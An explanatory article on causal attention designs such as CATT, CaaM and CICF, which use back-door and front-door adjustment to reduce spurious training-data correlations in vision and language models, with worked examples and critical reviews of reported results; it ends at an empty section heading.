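# Causal attention and causal transformers for reducing training-distribution bias in vision and language models

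## What is causal attention, and what bias is it meant to remove?

Causal attention is a family of neural-network designs, dating from about 2020, that aim to keep a model from relying on coincidences in its training data. If most birds in the training photographs stand on bare ground, a model can learn to associate bare ground with birds, and it may then label a bear on the same ground as a bird. The designs change the model's attention layers, which weigh and mix the pieces of an input. Their formulas come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates cause and effect from mere correlation. A causal transformer uses these attention layers in a transformer, the type of network behind most current language and vision models.

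"Causal attention" and "causal transformer" both have other uses, and the more common use of "causal attention" has nothing to do with bias. In work on language models, it usually means causal masking, which lets a token (a word or a piece of one) attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "She is very smart". A model predicting "very" should not see "smart", because that word will not exist yet when the model writes its own text. The mask adds zero to the attention score of every permitted token and minus infinity to the score of every later one, which drives the later tokens' weights to zero. "Causal" here refers to order in time, and the mask does not stop a model from learning a spurious link, such as treating ground in an image as a sign of a bird. The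 paper also relaxes the mask for image tokens, which have no natural reading order. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in images, letting image tokens attend to the later text raised the score from 32.0 to 38.5, but this gain came from the extra information rather than from removing a spurious link.

*Causal Transformer for Estimating Counterfactual Outcomes* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2022) uses the name "causal transformer" for a different kind of model, which reads a patient's record over time and estimates how the patient would fare under a treatment the doctors might choose. Three subnetworks process past treatments, past outcomes and other measurements such as blood pressure. Their combined representation is trained to predict the next outcome while carrying as little information as possible about which treatment the patient is getting. The causal question here is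 about the effects of treatments, not about which part of a picture or sentence a model should use. *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) lists this Causal Transformer as a baseline and describes its blocks as applying "causal attention", which in that model again means a mask over later time steps. Calling the mask "causal masking" is clearer, and leaves "causal attention" for a layer designed to imitate a causal intervention.

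### Queries, keys and values

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* in 2017. The model first converts its input into a list of tokens, which in an image may be square patches or detected objects. It then multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The layer matches queries with keys, and the values contain the content it passes on.

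To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with every key. It divides each result by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of the key vectors, because long vectors would otherwise produce very large scores. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

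Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Suppose the query comes from the part of an image that shows a person, and its scaled scores against a horse, a carriage and a tree are 2, 1 and 0. The attention weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. About two thirds of what the layer adds to its description of the person therefore comes from the horse, and all later layers use that mixture.

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, so image regions attend to other regions of the same image. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. In image captioning, for example, the queries come from the partly written caption and the keys and values from the image. Self-attention and cross-attention are both usually in-sample, because the keys and values belong to the current input. Cross-sample attention instead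 takes its keys and values from other training examples, in practice from a compressed dictionary of them.

### Why the weights follow co-occurrence

Attention layers are trained without labels for where they should attend. A captioning dataset pairs images with sentences but does not record which region goes with which word, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks*. The model learns the attention weights only through the loss, which measures how wrong the final prediction was. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives how this changes the scores in a softmax layer. A token's score rises if its value helps the prediction more than the weighted average of all the values does, and falls if it helps less. The update does not depend on why a token helps, so the ground beneath a bird can gain weight in the same way as the bird's wing.

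Two theoretical studies of models that predict the next word make the link to co-occurrence more exact. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Scan and Snap* that training a one-layer transformer shifts attention towards tokens that often occur with the query token and away from those that occur with it less often. Attention in their model also favours tokens that appear with only one answer over tokens that appear with many. By analogy, it would favour ground that appears almost exclusively behind birds. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including very long inputs, no information about word order, and an output layer that learns much faster than the attention layer. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) dropped several of these simplifications in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*. They showed that early in training the query-key weights stay close to a fixed combination of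 text statistics, which describe which token tends to follow which and which tokens tend to share a context. In their experiments, the match also held beyond the early stage.

The same process teaches a model the useful link between "bird" and "flew", the example Im and colleagues start from. Removing every learned co-occurrence would therefore remove useful links too, and the statistics don't identify which links will hold in other data.

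In a captioning example from Yang and colleagues, many training images carry the caption "person riding horse", so self-attention learns to infer "riding" by relating the person to the horse. Given a test image of a person driving a horse-drawn carriage, the model still relates the person to the horse, ignores the carriage and writes "riding". *Show, Deconfound and Tell* (2022) describes a captioning transformer that writes "fork" for a spoon because forks more often lie next to cake. Text-only models make similar errors. In *Causality for Large Language Models*, Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024) report that Llama 3 took "he" to be the physician in "The physician hired the secretary because he is highly recommended", an error they attribute to the association of "she" with secretaries.

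Training on more data does not necessarily reduce this bias. Yang and colleagues give the example of LXMERT, a vision-language model whose attention on some images was right before large-scale pre-training and wrong after it. In the pre-training data, "Sport+Man" appears 213 times more than "Sport+Screen". They argue that much of the imbalance comes from the world rather than from careless collection, since there are more red apples than green ones. The usual pre-training tasks do little to counteract this. *DeVLBert* (2021) objects that guessing a hidden word or object from its surroundings rewards a model for learning which things occur together.

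All these are spurious correlations, meaning links between input and label that hold in the training data but not where the model is used. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, explain why models learn them in ordinary training. Training minimises the average loss over all examples, and that objective does not include the misleading attribute. If the attribute correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the real features, the model will rely on it. Errors on the few exceptions barely raise the average loss. Ye and colleagues cite pneumonia-detection networks that relied on metal markers in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease.

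A link of this kind does no visible damage on an in-distribution test, which draws its examples from the same distribution as the training data. The damage appears under distribution shift, when the model meets data that differ from its training data. A shifted test exposes it by deliberately breaking the training correlations. In *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) ran both kinds of test on ResNet18, a standard image network, with and without an added attention module. Attention raised accuracy on the in-distribution test but lowered it on the shifted test. In their example, most training birds stood on the ground, so attention settled on the ground and the network classified a bear photographed there as "bird".

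### Causal graphs and interventions

The correlation between ground and birds is real in the training set, so the correlation alone cannot show that it is the wrong one to use. Showing that requires assumptions about what causes what. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) gave these assumptions a standard form, the causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graph represents a set of equations in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random disturbance. The substantive claims are in the missing arrows, each of which means that one variable does not directly influence another.

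Wang and colleagues draw a graph for image recognition with four variables. X is the image, Y is the label, S is the context (ground, water, sky), and M is a part of the object that stays the same across contexts, such as a wing. Context influences both what appears in the image (S → X) and the label (S → Y). That makes S a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate without either causing the other. The route X ← S → Y is called a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into X. The wing is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on its effect (X → M → Y). A method that removes the influence of S should preserve the influence of M.

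The arrow S → Y in this graph is questionable, because scenery does not make an animal a bird. Wang and colleagues justify it by saying that a model inevitably uses the context as a cue, but this mixes how trained models behave with how labels arise. Yang and colleagues choose a different confounder, common-sense knowledge such as "person can ride horse", which shapes both the scenes that people photograph and the objects and sentences that come from those scenes. Nobody can read the value of this confounder from a dataset.

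Adjusting for the wrong variable can create bias, so the direction of the arrows in a causal graph matters. *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the confounder with the collider, a variable that two others both influence. Holding a confounder fixed removes a false association between its effects, while holding a collider fixed creates one between its causes, even if they were independent before.

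An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside. In Pearl's account, which still used the notation set(x), this means replacing the equation that normally determines X with X = x. On the causal graph, it removes every arrow into X and leaves the rest intact. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning*, a survey, describes ordinary conditioning as passive observation and intervention as active alteration. If X is an image feature and Y is the label, P(Y | X) is the probability of the label among images that happen to contain the feature, while P(Y | do(X)) is its probability if someone put the feature into images regardless of the scenery. The two can differ greatly when there is a confounder.

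### The back-door formula, with numbers

If the confounder S appears in the data, back-door adjustment gives the effect of the intervention without anyone carrying it out:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σₛ P(Y | X, s) P(s)

Σₛ denotes a sum over every value s that the confounder can take. P(Y | X, s) is the probability of the label given the feature within that context, and P(s) is the context's overall share of the data. Ordinary conditioning expands into almost the same expression, P(Y | X) = Σₛ P(Y | X, s) P(s | X), but its last factor weights each context by how often it accompanies the feature. With P(s), a context's weight doesn't depend on the feature, which removes the association between the two. Pearl proved the adjustment formula for any set of variables that blocks every back-door path and contains no effect of X.

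To see the size of the correction, suppose half of the images show ground and half show water. X is now a single feature, a wing-like shape that is either present or absent.

| Context | Share of images | Shape present | Bird, if shape present | Bird, if shape absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Water | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Among images with the shape, 80% show ground, since the shape is four times as common in ground images. The observed probability of a bird given the shape is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Among images without the shape, only 20% show ground, and the probability of a bird is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. The shape appears to raise the probability of a bird by 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56.

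Back-door adjustment replaces the 80/20 weights with the overall shares of the two contexts, which are 0.5 each. With the shape, the probability becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, and without it 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40. The adjustment removes the 0.36 that came from the context and leaves a difference of 0.20, which is the difference the shape makes both on ground (0.9 against 0.7) and on water (0.3 against 0.1).

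If the model is later given images in which the pairing is reversed, with the shape in 20% of ground scenes and 80% of water scenes and everything else unchanged, the observed difference falls to 0.42 − 0.58 = −0.16. The shape now appears to be evidence against a bird, but the adjusted difference is still 0.20. On data like the original, 0.78 remains the better estimate for an image with the shape when nothing else about the image is known, so using the adjusted figure would not improve a model's results on an in-distribution test.

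Computing the sum also requires a context label for every image and examples of every class in every context. If a combination is missing from the data, such as Wang and colleagues' example of a fish in the sky, the corresponding term P(Y | X, s) can't be estimated from it.

### The front-door formula

Front-door adjustment is Pearl's route for cases where the confounder goes unrecorded. It uses a mediator M in place of the confounder:

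P(Y | do(X)) = Σₘ P(m | X) Σₓ′ P(Y | m, x′) P(x′)

Here m ranges over the values of the mediator, and x′ ranges over all the values X takes in the data, not just the one whose effect is in question. P(x′) is how often each x′ occurs.

Pearl illustrates it with smoking (X), lung cancer (Y) and tar in the lungs (M). An unobserved genotype might cause both cancer and a craving for nicotine, so smokers could have more cancer even if smoking were harmless. The formula splits the problem into two stages. Nothing confounds the effect of smoking on tar, so the plain frequency P(m | X) measures it. Tar and cancer are also connected by a back-door path, which runs from tar back to smoking, then to the genotype, then to cancer. Adjusting for smoking blocks this path and gives the effect of tar on cancer, which is the inner sum. Combining the two stages gives the effect of smoking on cancer without using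 the genotype, provided that tar carries the whole effect and the genotype affects tar only through smoking.

Front-door adjustment is appealing for an attention layer because nobody has to specify the confounder. Yang and colleagues treat X as the input and the mediator as whatever the layer selects from it, so the values x′ are other inputs.

### Three families of design

Running a network separately for every background in the world or every image in its training set is impractical, so each design needs a substitute for these sums that takes little computation.

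One family of causal attention methods attends to other samples. CATT, a module by Yang and colleagues, adds cross-sample attention to the usual in-sample attention. The cross-sample attention uses a compressed dictionary of the training set in place of the sum over x′ in the front-door adjustment.

Another family of methods computes complementary attention maps over the same image. CaaM, a module by Wang and colleagues, computes one map for the object and an opposite map for the context. It uses the context map to sort the training images into groups for a back-door adjustment, so people don't have to label the groups.

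The remaining family stores a confounder dictionary, a set of vectors meant to represent the confounder's values, such as typical backgrounds or objects. The layer attends to the dictionary and treats the result as the back-door sum. *DeVLBert* applies back-door adjustment to vision-language pre-training. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) makes the correspondence explicit for cross-attention, with trainable keys representing the confounder's states and the weighted sum over the stored values representing the sum over s. However, attention weights normally depend on the input, while P(s) by definition does not, so treating the two sums as equivalent needs justification. *Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning* (2024), which studies agents that follow natural-language directions through buildings, combines families. It applies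 back-door adjustment to the confounders it can list in advance and front-door adjustment to the rest, and implements the front-door part with ordinary multi-head attention, which runs several attention operations in parallel.

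## How does attention to other training samples imitate an intervention?

CATT keeps the ordinary attention layer and puts a second one beside it, which attends to a summary of the whole training set. Yang and colleagues derive this layout from the front-door formula. They divide an attention model into a selector, which picks some content M out of the input X, and a predictor, which turns M into the output Y. When a model answers a question about an image, M is the handful of regions that the attention weights favour. Ordinary training fits the two parts together:

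P(Y | X) = Σₘ P(m | X) P(Y | m)

The attention weights represent P(m | X). Yang and colleagues call the resulting weighted average "in-sample sampling" because every candidate m comes from the current input.

The bias enters through P(Y | m). The selected content M depends on the input X, and an unrecorded confounder C affects both X and the output Y, so the back-door path M ← X ← C → Y connects M to Y. In captioning data, for example, snowboards mostly appear with men, so a predictor can learn to write "man" from the snowboard region without using the region that shows the person.

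Front-door adjustment replaces P(Y | m) with the effect of setting m from outside:

P(Y | do(m)) = Σₓ′ P(x′) P(Y | m, x′)

This sum, which Yang and colleagues call cross-sample sampling, pairs the selected content with every input x′ in the data and weights each pair by how common x′ is. The predictor would receive the person from the snowboard photograph together with a bike or a mirror from other images. The snowboard would no longer reliably predict the word "man", so the predictor would have to learn the word from the person. Yang and colleagues expect the selector to improve too, since selecting the person would then lower the loss. Substituting the second formula into the first gives Pearl's full front-door formula.

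### Moving the averages inside the network

Computing the formula exactly requires running the predictor once for every pair of m and x′. MS COCO, the captioning dataset in these experiments, has 113,287 training images in its usual split, so a single prediction would take more than 100,000 runs. Yang and colleagues avoid this by using the normalized weighted geometric mean, an approximation that averages the predictor's inputs instead of its outputs.

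The predictor computes a score g for each possible answer, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The formula asks for the ordinary arithmetic mean of those probabilities over all x′. The approximation uses a geometric mean: it raises each probability to the power of its weight P(x′), multiplies the results and rescales them to add up to one. Since softmax probabilities are proportional to e raised to the scores, multiplying probabilities amounts to adding scores. The outcome is the softmax of the average score:

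Σₓ′ P(x′) softmax[g(m, x′)] ≈ softmax[Σₓ′ P(x′) g(m, x′)]

If g is linear, the average score equals the score of the average input. Treating m in the same way gives

P(Y | do(X)) ≈ softmax[g(M̂, X̂)]

where M̂ is the average of the selected content and X̂ is the average of the other inputs. The predictor now runs only once.

To see how much error this approximation can introduce, suppose the only answers are "man" and "woman", and two inputs x′ are equally common. With one input, "man" scores 4 higher than "woman", and with the other the scores are equal. The probabilities of "man" are then 0.98 and 0.50, so the true average is 0.74. The approximation instead averages the score differences, 4 and 0, to get 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. The approximation is close to the true average when x′ hardly affects the scores, but then the adjustment has little to correct.

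CATT often does not meet the linearity condition, because it passes M̂ and X̂ through many further nonlinear attention layers before the final prediction.

### Two attention layers side by side

Ordinary attention already produces an average of selected content, so it can supply M̂. Yang and colleagues compute X̂ with the same operation but different keys and values:

M̂ = softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ / √d) V₁

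X̂ = softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ / √d) V₂

The first line is in-sample attention, and the second is cross-sample attention, which takes its keys and values from the dictionary. The queries in both lines come from the current input.

The query in the second line is hard to reconcile with the formula. P(x′) doesn't depend on the current image, so an average that followed the formula would use no query. Yang and colleagues point out that X̂ would then be the same vector for every input. They keep the query and describe it as a way to increase the model's representational power. The layer therefore gives the most weight to the dictionary entries that best match each image, instead of weighting all entries by their frequency, so it is unclear whether it still performs a front-door adjustment.

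Yang and colleagues initialise the dictionary by running K-means, a clustering algorithm, on features from the training set. K-means sorts these vectors into a chosen number of groups, and the average of each group becomes a dictionary entry. For images, the vectors describe regions found by an object detector, so each entry summarises many similar regions, whereas x′ in the formula is a whole input. The Transformer and LXMERT versions have 500 image entries and 500 word entries. A version for an older captioning model, Bottom-Up Top-Down, has 1,000 image entries. Training then updates the entries along with the rest of the network, so they can move away from their initial averages.

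In a deep network, the in-sample and cross-sample outputs could also become too different to compare meaningfully. To prevent this, the two layers use the same learned matrices to produce their queries, keys and values, so CATT adds only the dictionaries to the Transformer's parameters. At the end, the model concatenates M̂ and X̂ into one longer vector, and the final predictor learns how to use each half.

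The Transformer captioner has six encoder layers for the image and six decoder layers for the sentence. The first encoder layer takes the image's regions and the image dictionary, and the first decoder layer takes the partly written sentence and the word dictionary. An in-sample stream and a cross-sample stream then run through the network in parallel, and the decoder uses both of the encoder's outputs. LXMERT has separate encoders for images and language, followed by a decoder that relates the two. Yang and colleagues put CATT into all five of its image layers, all nine language layers and all five decoder blocks. Each decoder block has four CATT modules: two connect image and text, and two each work within a single modality.

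Cross-sample attention adds the most computation in the first layer, where it makes on the order of K × n comparisons for K dictionary entries and n input tokens. It returns one vector per query, so later layers handle n vectors in each stream and add only about n × n comparisons each. For 36 image regions and 500 entries, the first layer adds 18,000 comparisons per attention head to the usual 1,296, while each later layer adds another 1,296. Pre-training LXMERT with CATT took 960 hours of GPU time on GTX 1080 Ti cards, about 18% more than the 816 hours for plain LXMERT in the CATT paper's own run.

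### What CATT improved

For captioning, Yang and colleagues tested the Transformer and Bottom-Up Top-Down, which is based on an LSTM (a type of recurrent network). The main score, CIDEr-D, measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones and gives more weight to informative phrases. CHAIRs is the percentage of captions that name an object absent from the image. The last three rows of the table show how often the captions used the right word for a person's gender, an attribute such as colour, or an action.

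| Measure | LSTM | LSTM with CATT | Transformer | Transformer with CATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr-D (higher is better) | 125.3 | 128.3 | 128.5 | 131.7 |
| CHAIRs (lower is better) | 13.5 | 10.7 | 12.1 | 9.7 |
| Gender words correct | 77% | 85% | 82% | 92% |
| Attribute words correct | 41% | 51% | 47% | 56% |
| Action words correct | 52% | 60% | 55% | 64% |

In 2021, the Transformer with CATT also scored slightly above more elaborate captioners such as the Meshed-Memory Transformer, which reached 131.2 CIDEr-D. All these models were trained partly on a reward for caption quality, so none had that advantage over the others.

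LXMERT with CATT correctly answered 73.04% of the questions in VQA2.0, which are about COCO images. The published figure for plain LXMERT was 72.54%, but Yang and colleagues got 72.18% when they ran its code, so the gain is 0.50 or 0.86 points depending on the baseline. UNITER, a competing model, had reached 72.91% after pre-training on 4.2 million images, while LXMERT with CATT used 180,000. Accuracy improved most on questions with a number as the answer, rising from 52.63% to 55.48% for LXMERT and from 44.21% to 48.96% for the LSTM model. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of better attention, since a model must attend to every relevant object to count them.

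These captioning and VQA splits are in-distribution tests. The test images come from the same collection as the training images, and annotators described or questioned them in the same way, so snowboards still tend to appear with men. The training correlations therefore remain useful, and removing them should not by itself raise the overall score. The gains in CIDEr-D and VQA accuracy need another explanation, at least in part, such as the extra information or capacity from the second attention layer. The results for absent objects and gender words are more direct evidence about bias, but a captioner that simply recognised objects and people better would also improve on them. None of these tests reverses the pairing of men and snowboards, which would help distinguish reduced bias from better recognition.

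### How much of the gain depends on the dictionary's contents?

Yang and colleagues also removed or changed parts of CATT one at a time. The results below come from local validation data.

| Version | Transformer captioning, CIDEr-D | LXMERT on VQA2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No CATT | 128.5 | 69.52% |
| Random starting dictionary | 129.8 | 69.81% |
| K-means dictionary, separate parameters | 130.6 | 70.05% |
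| K-means dictionary, 100 entries | 131.1 | 70.12% |
| K-means dictionary, 200 entries | 131.4 | 70.29% |
| K-means dictionary, 500 entries | 131.7 | 70.40% |

When the dictionary starts as random vectors, captioning gains 1.3 of the full 3.2 points and LXMERT gains 0.29 of 0.88, so part of the benefit does not require starting with a summary of other training samples. But starting with K-means clearly helps, which suggests that realistic features are useful to the network in some way.

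The experiment can't establish that the contents of the dictionary are irrelevant, because training updates the random vectors. They may come to resemble real features, or become a general-purpose memory that helps with prediction but has little to do with other samples. The advantage of K-means initialization doesn't prove that the model performs an intervention either, since sensible starting values often make a network easier to train. Freezing the random dictionary would have separated the effect of its initial contents from the effect of what it learns later. Testing a version with the same number of extra parameters but no causal interpretation would also have been informative.

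A dictionary of a hundred entries produces 2.6 points of the 3.2-point gain in captioning. The method therefore needs little compute, but such a small dictionary can only coarsely summarize the inputs that the front-door formula sums over.

### Where the recipe came from

Most of these ingredients appeared a year before CATT. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (Yang, Zhang and Cai, 2020) identified the pre-training dataset as the confounder. Captioning models usually rely on an object detector already trained on this dataset. The dataset influences how the detector represents an image and, through its categories, which words the captioner connects to those representations. In the captioning data, 54% of mentions of "remote" occurred with "person", so a captioner could mention a person when captioning a picture of a remote control on a bed. Developers typically keep the detector and discard its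 training data, so the paper used front-door adjustment.

They built their mediator from 9,590 simple facts, such as "Apple Is Red" and "Car AtLocation Road", collected from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations. They rejected attended image regions because these cover only the concepts in the current picture. The captioner retrieves facts related to the image and uses them to choose its words. An attention module averages over a learned dictionary of training-image features, which serves as x′. Because they had searched ConceptNet using particular words, they treated those words as another confounder and added a back-door adjustment for them. CATT later went back to attended regions as the mediator, so it doesn't need a knowledge base.

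The 2020 experiments show what each step contributed to the LSTM captioner:

| Version | CIDEr-D | CHAIRs | Gender words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original captioner | 125.3 | 13.7 | 81% |
| With ConceptNet facts | 126.5 | 12.3 | 83% |
| With facts and training-feature dictionary | 127.6 | 10.5 | 89% |
| With search-word adjustment as well | 128.2 | 10.2 | 90% |

The accuracy figure averages over words, so a rare word counts as much as a common one. This makes it a better measure of bias than plain accuracy, which a model can raise by favouring "man". The largest improvement on gender words came with the training-feature dictionary, as one would expect from the causal account. But that dictionary also added ten million trainable parameters (10,000 entries of 1,000 numbers each), and the experiment had no control with as many extra parameters of another kind. The measure itself is also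 somewhat uncertain. The original LSTM captioner had the same CIDEr-D score in the CATT experiments as it did here, but it chose the right gender word 77% of the time there and 81% here.

Yang and colleagues let the average over the search words depend on the words written so far, though they acknowledged that the causal graph did not justify this. Otherwise the average would have been the same throughout the caption. They also noted that their derivation assumed a linear layer while the captioners used more complicated ones, and they justified this by the improved results. CATT makes similar departures when it uses a query to average over training features and applies the approximation to nonlinear layers.

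### Video, navigation and fake news

*Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering* (Liu, Li and Lin, 2022) extends the method to questions about events in videos. One of its examples is a question about the colour of a vehicle in an accident. If the answer is usually "white", a model may give that answer even when the video shows a black vehicle. For language, the paper's system, CMCIR, extracts the subject, action and object of a question and applies a back-door adjustment based on how often the phrases occur. For video, it uses in-sample and cross-sample attention, with one branch for appearance and another for motion.

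CMCIR clusters the training features into 512 groups but compares the current clip with only a random subset of this dictionary. The subset has as many vectors as the clip, and the layer multiplies the two sets element by element, whereas CATT takes dot products between all pairs. Like CATT, CMCIR then concatenates the in-sample and cross-sample results.

The main test was SUTD-TrafficQA, which has 62,535 questions about 10,090 traffic videos. CMCIR answered 38.58% correctly, compared with 37.05% for Eclipse, the best earlier system. Removing the visual front-door module lowered the score to 37.68%, and removing both adjustments lowered it to 37.42%, still above Eclipse. On MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short video clips, the rest of the system accounted for a larger share of the improvement. CMCIR scored 43.7% and the best earlier system 39.0%, but CMCIR without either adjustment scored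 42.0%.

Some of the traffic questions ask what would have happened if an event had not occurred. CMCIR beat the best competing result on these by 4.64 points, but they don't test it under a shift in the data, because the test videos and answers still come from the datasets' ordinary splits. Liu and colleagues attribute weak results on rare question types to remaining data bias. For example, the MSVD-QA test set has only 28 "where" questions.

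Navigation is a harder test because an agent can enter buildings it never saw in training. GOAT, the system in *Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning*, combines back-door and front-door adjustment. Its back-door dictionaries cover 50 room types and 74 words for landmarks and directions, while the front-door adjustment is meant to account for decoration styles, ways of phrasing instructions and typical routes.

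Each entry in GOAT's front-door dictionaries comes from a compressed version of a full sequence, such as an instruction or a route, so it is closer to x′ in the formula than CATT's image regions are. The compression module is trained to match routes with the instructions that describe them. GOAT adds the in-sample and cross-sample averages instead of concatenating them. A learned gate then sets how much of this adjusted vector to mix with the original one for each token. GOAT also applies the adjustment to features inside the network. The stated reason is that an approximation aimed at the final softmax may leave biased features in earlier layers.

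On R2R, a dataset of step-by-step directions through real buildings, an agent succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal. In unseen buildings, the success rate was 75.27% without either adjustment, 76.50% with the front-door module alone and 77.82% with both. This is evidence that the adjustments help under distribution shift, but new buildings differ from old ones in many ways, so the test does not isolate a particular spurious correlation.

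Comparing results in seen and unseen buildings makes the causal interpretation less certain. On a score that also rewards short routes, GOAT's relative improvement over the earlier system BEVBert was 7.41% in seen buildings, 6.45% in the unseen validation buildings and 4.74% in the unseen test buildings. If the gain came mainly from removing building-specific shortcuts, it should have been larger in the unseen buildings. However, GOAT and BEVBert also differ in other ways, and the GOAT experiments that switch the adjustments on and off cover only unseen buildings.

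Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Deconfounded Reasoning for Multimodal Fake News Detection via Causal Intervention*, applied the method to news videos on social media. A filter or editing style may be common in fake videos without making a video fake. Since nobody has a complete list of such styles, their system, CIMDD, handles them with front-door adjustment. The dictionary for this step has 128 entries, each a real sample chosen at random from a K-means cluster. A back-door module uses 20 categories of words that are frequent in fake news. Another module keeps a dictionary of paired video and audio examples, because solemn music over rapid cuts can mislead a detector even if neither would alone.

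The researchers sorted the videos by date, trained on the earliest 70% and tested on the latest 15%. On FakeSV, a collection of Chinese news videos, CIMDD reached 86.91% accuracy, compared with 82.64% for the best earlier detector. Accuracy fell to 84.13% without the visual front-door module and to 81.73% without any of the causal modules. The visual module made a smaller difference to the F1-score, which reflects both false alarms and missed cases, raising it from 83.81 to 84.82.

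The training and test data probably differ somewhat because they were split by date, and news topics and editing styles change over time. But the researchers did not repeat the experiment with a random split, so it is unclear whether the modules help more when the data have shifted. Adding all three modules to FANVN, an older detector, raised accuracy by 3.56 points on FakeSV but by only 0.54 points on FVC, a collection of YouTube videos.

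### Replacing the dictionary with gradients

In all of these designs, the predictor receives information about other samples and has to learn how to use it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning*, warn that a network given concatenated features can learn to ignore those from other samples. Their method, CICF, instead brings in other samples through their effect on the network's parameters.

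CICF divides an image classifier into an early part h and a later part f. The early part turns an image x into features h(x), which serve as the mediator m. Since h always returns the same features for the same image, m has only one possible value for each x, and the outer sum in the front-door formula disappears. This leaves an average over other images x′, and CICF has to define what it means to predict the label of x in the presence of x′.

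It does so with a trial training step. Let θ be the parameters of f, and let gₓ′ be the gradient of the loss on x′, which indicates how a small change in each parameter would affect that loss. Moving against this gradient by a step of size α gives the parameters θ − αgₓ′. CICF takes the prediction that f would make for x after this step as its version of P(Y | m, x′). A separate step for every x′ would be too expensive, but for small steps the average prediction is close to the prediction after one average step:

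P(Y | do(X = x)) ≈ f(h(x)) with parameters θ − αḡ, where ḡ = Σₓ′ P(x′) gₓ′

Even this average gradient would require a pass through the whole training set, so Li and colleagues estimate it from a sample. They cluster the images of each class into three groups and draw from every group in proportion to its size. PACS has seven classes, so they draw a sample of 256 images from 21 clusters. CICF takes the trial step, measures the loss on a different batch and then updates the original parameters to reduce that loss. Training therefore favours parameters from which a step that reduces the average loss on the training set also reduces the loss on the second batch. The classifier needs no dictionary or second attention layer.

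This procedure closely resembles model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which also takes a trial step on one batch and evaluates it on another. Li and colleagues present their derivation as a causal explanation of why MAML works. The main difference is that CICF's trial step is meant to represent the entire training set. Sampling from clusters instead of at random improved accuracy by 0.7 points in their tests.

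PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Li and colleagues trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, rotating through all four, so every test involved a shift in style. With ResNet-18, CICF raised average accuracy from 79.5% to 81.9% with simple image augmentation, such as flipping, and from 82.1% to 85.3% with stronger augmentation. MAML reached 79.6% and 81.4% in the same two settings, even though it had labels for the styles and CICF did not. All figures are averages over six runs.

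The gains were largest for sketches, which look least like the other images. With stronger augmentation, accuracy on sketches rose from 76.5% to 83.2%, while accuracy on photographs fell from 95.4% to 95.1%. We would expect roughly this pattern from a method that reduces reliance on colour and background. Average accuracy rose less on Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four styles, from 65.6% to 66.2%.

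The results are better supported than the causal explanation for them. If birds stand on the ground throughout the training set, a step based on the average gradient can strengthen the link between birds and ground. That link will also help with the birds in the second batch, and nothing in the objective identifies it as spurious. PACS may suit the method because its three training styles already break many links between a class and its appearance. The choice of mediator raises a similar doubt, because accuracy was highest when h was only the first stage of the network and the "selected" features were still close to the raw image. Li and colleagues think this worked best because it left more layers in f to learn from the adjusted objective.

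Li and colleagues report that clustering added 4.8% to the training time on PACS, excluding the time to compute the trial step for each update. Stronger augmentation alone raised the baseline from 79.5% to 82.1%, slightly more than CICF did with simple augmentation.

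## Does the front-door argument hold, and would it ensure robustness under shift?

CATT approximates the front-door formula, which gives the effect of an intervention only if the causal graph meets certain conditions. Guo, Wen and Shpitser (2026), in *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures*, restate Pearl's three conditions, known as the front-door criterion. For an input X, a mediator M and an output Y, they are:

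1. Full mediation: every directed path from X to Y passes through M.
2. An unconfounded mediator: no open back-door path connects X and M.
3. Blocking by the input: X blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

In Pearl's smoking example, the third condition means that tar is unrelated to the genotype among people with the same smoking habits.

Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, show that full mediation is the only condition the front-door formula always needs. Their proof considers a graph whose only path runs from X to Y and bypasses M. The formula then returns P(Y) for every value of X, so it finds no effect even though X does affect Y. They also give graphs where the formula remains correct despite violating one or both of the other conditions. Violating those conditions is therefore a reason to check the formula, but doesn't prove that it fails.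 Suitable mediators are hard to find in practice, and *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) describes the criterion as rarely applied in empirical research and virtually absent from the social sciences.

### CATT's own graph

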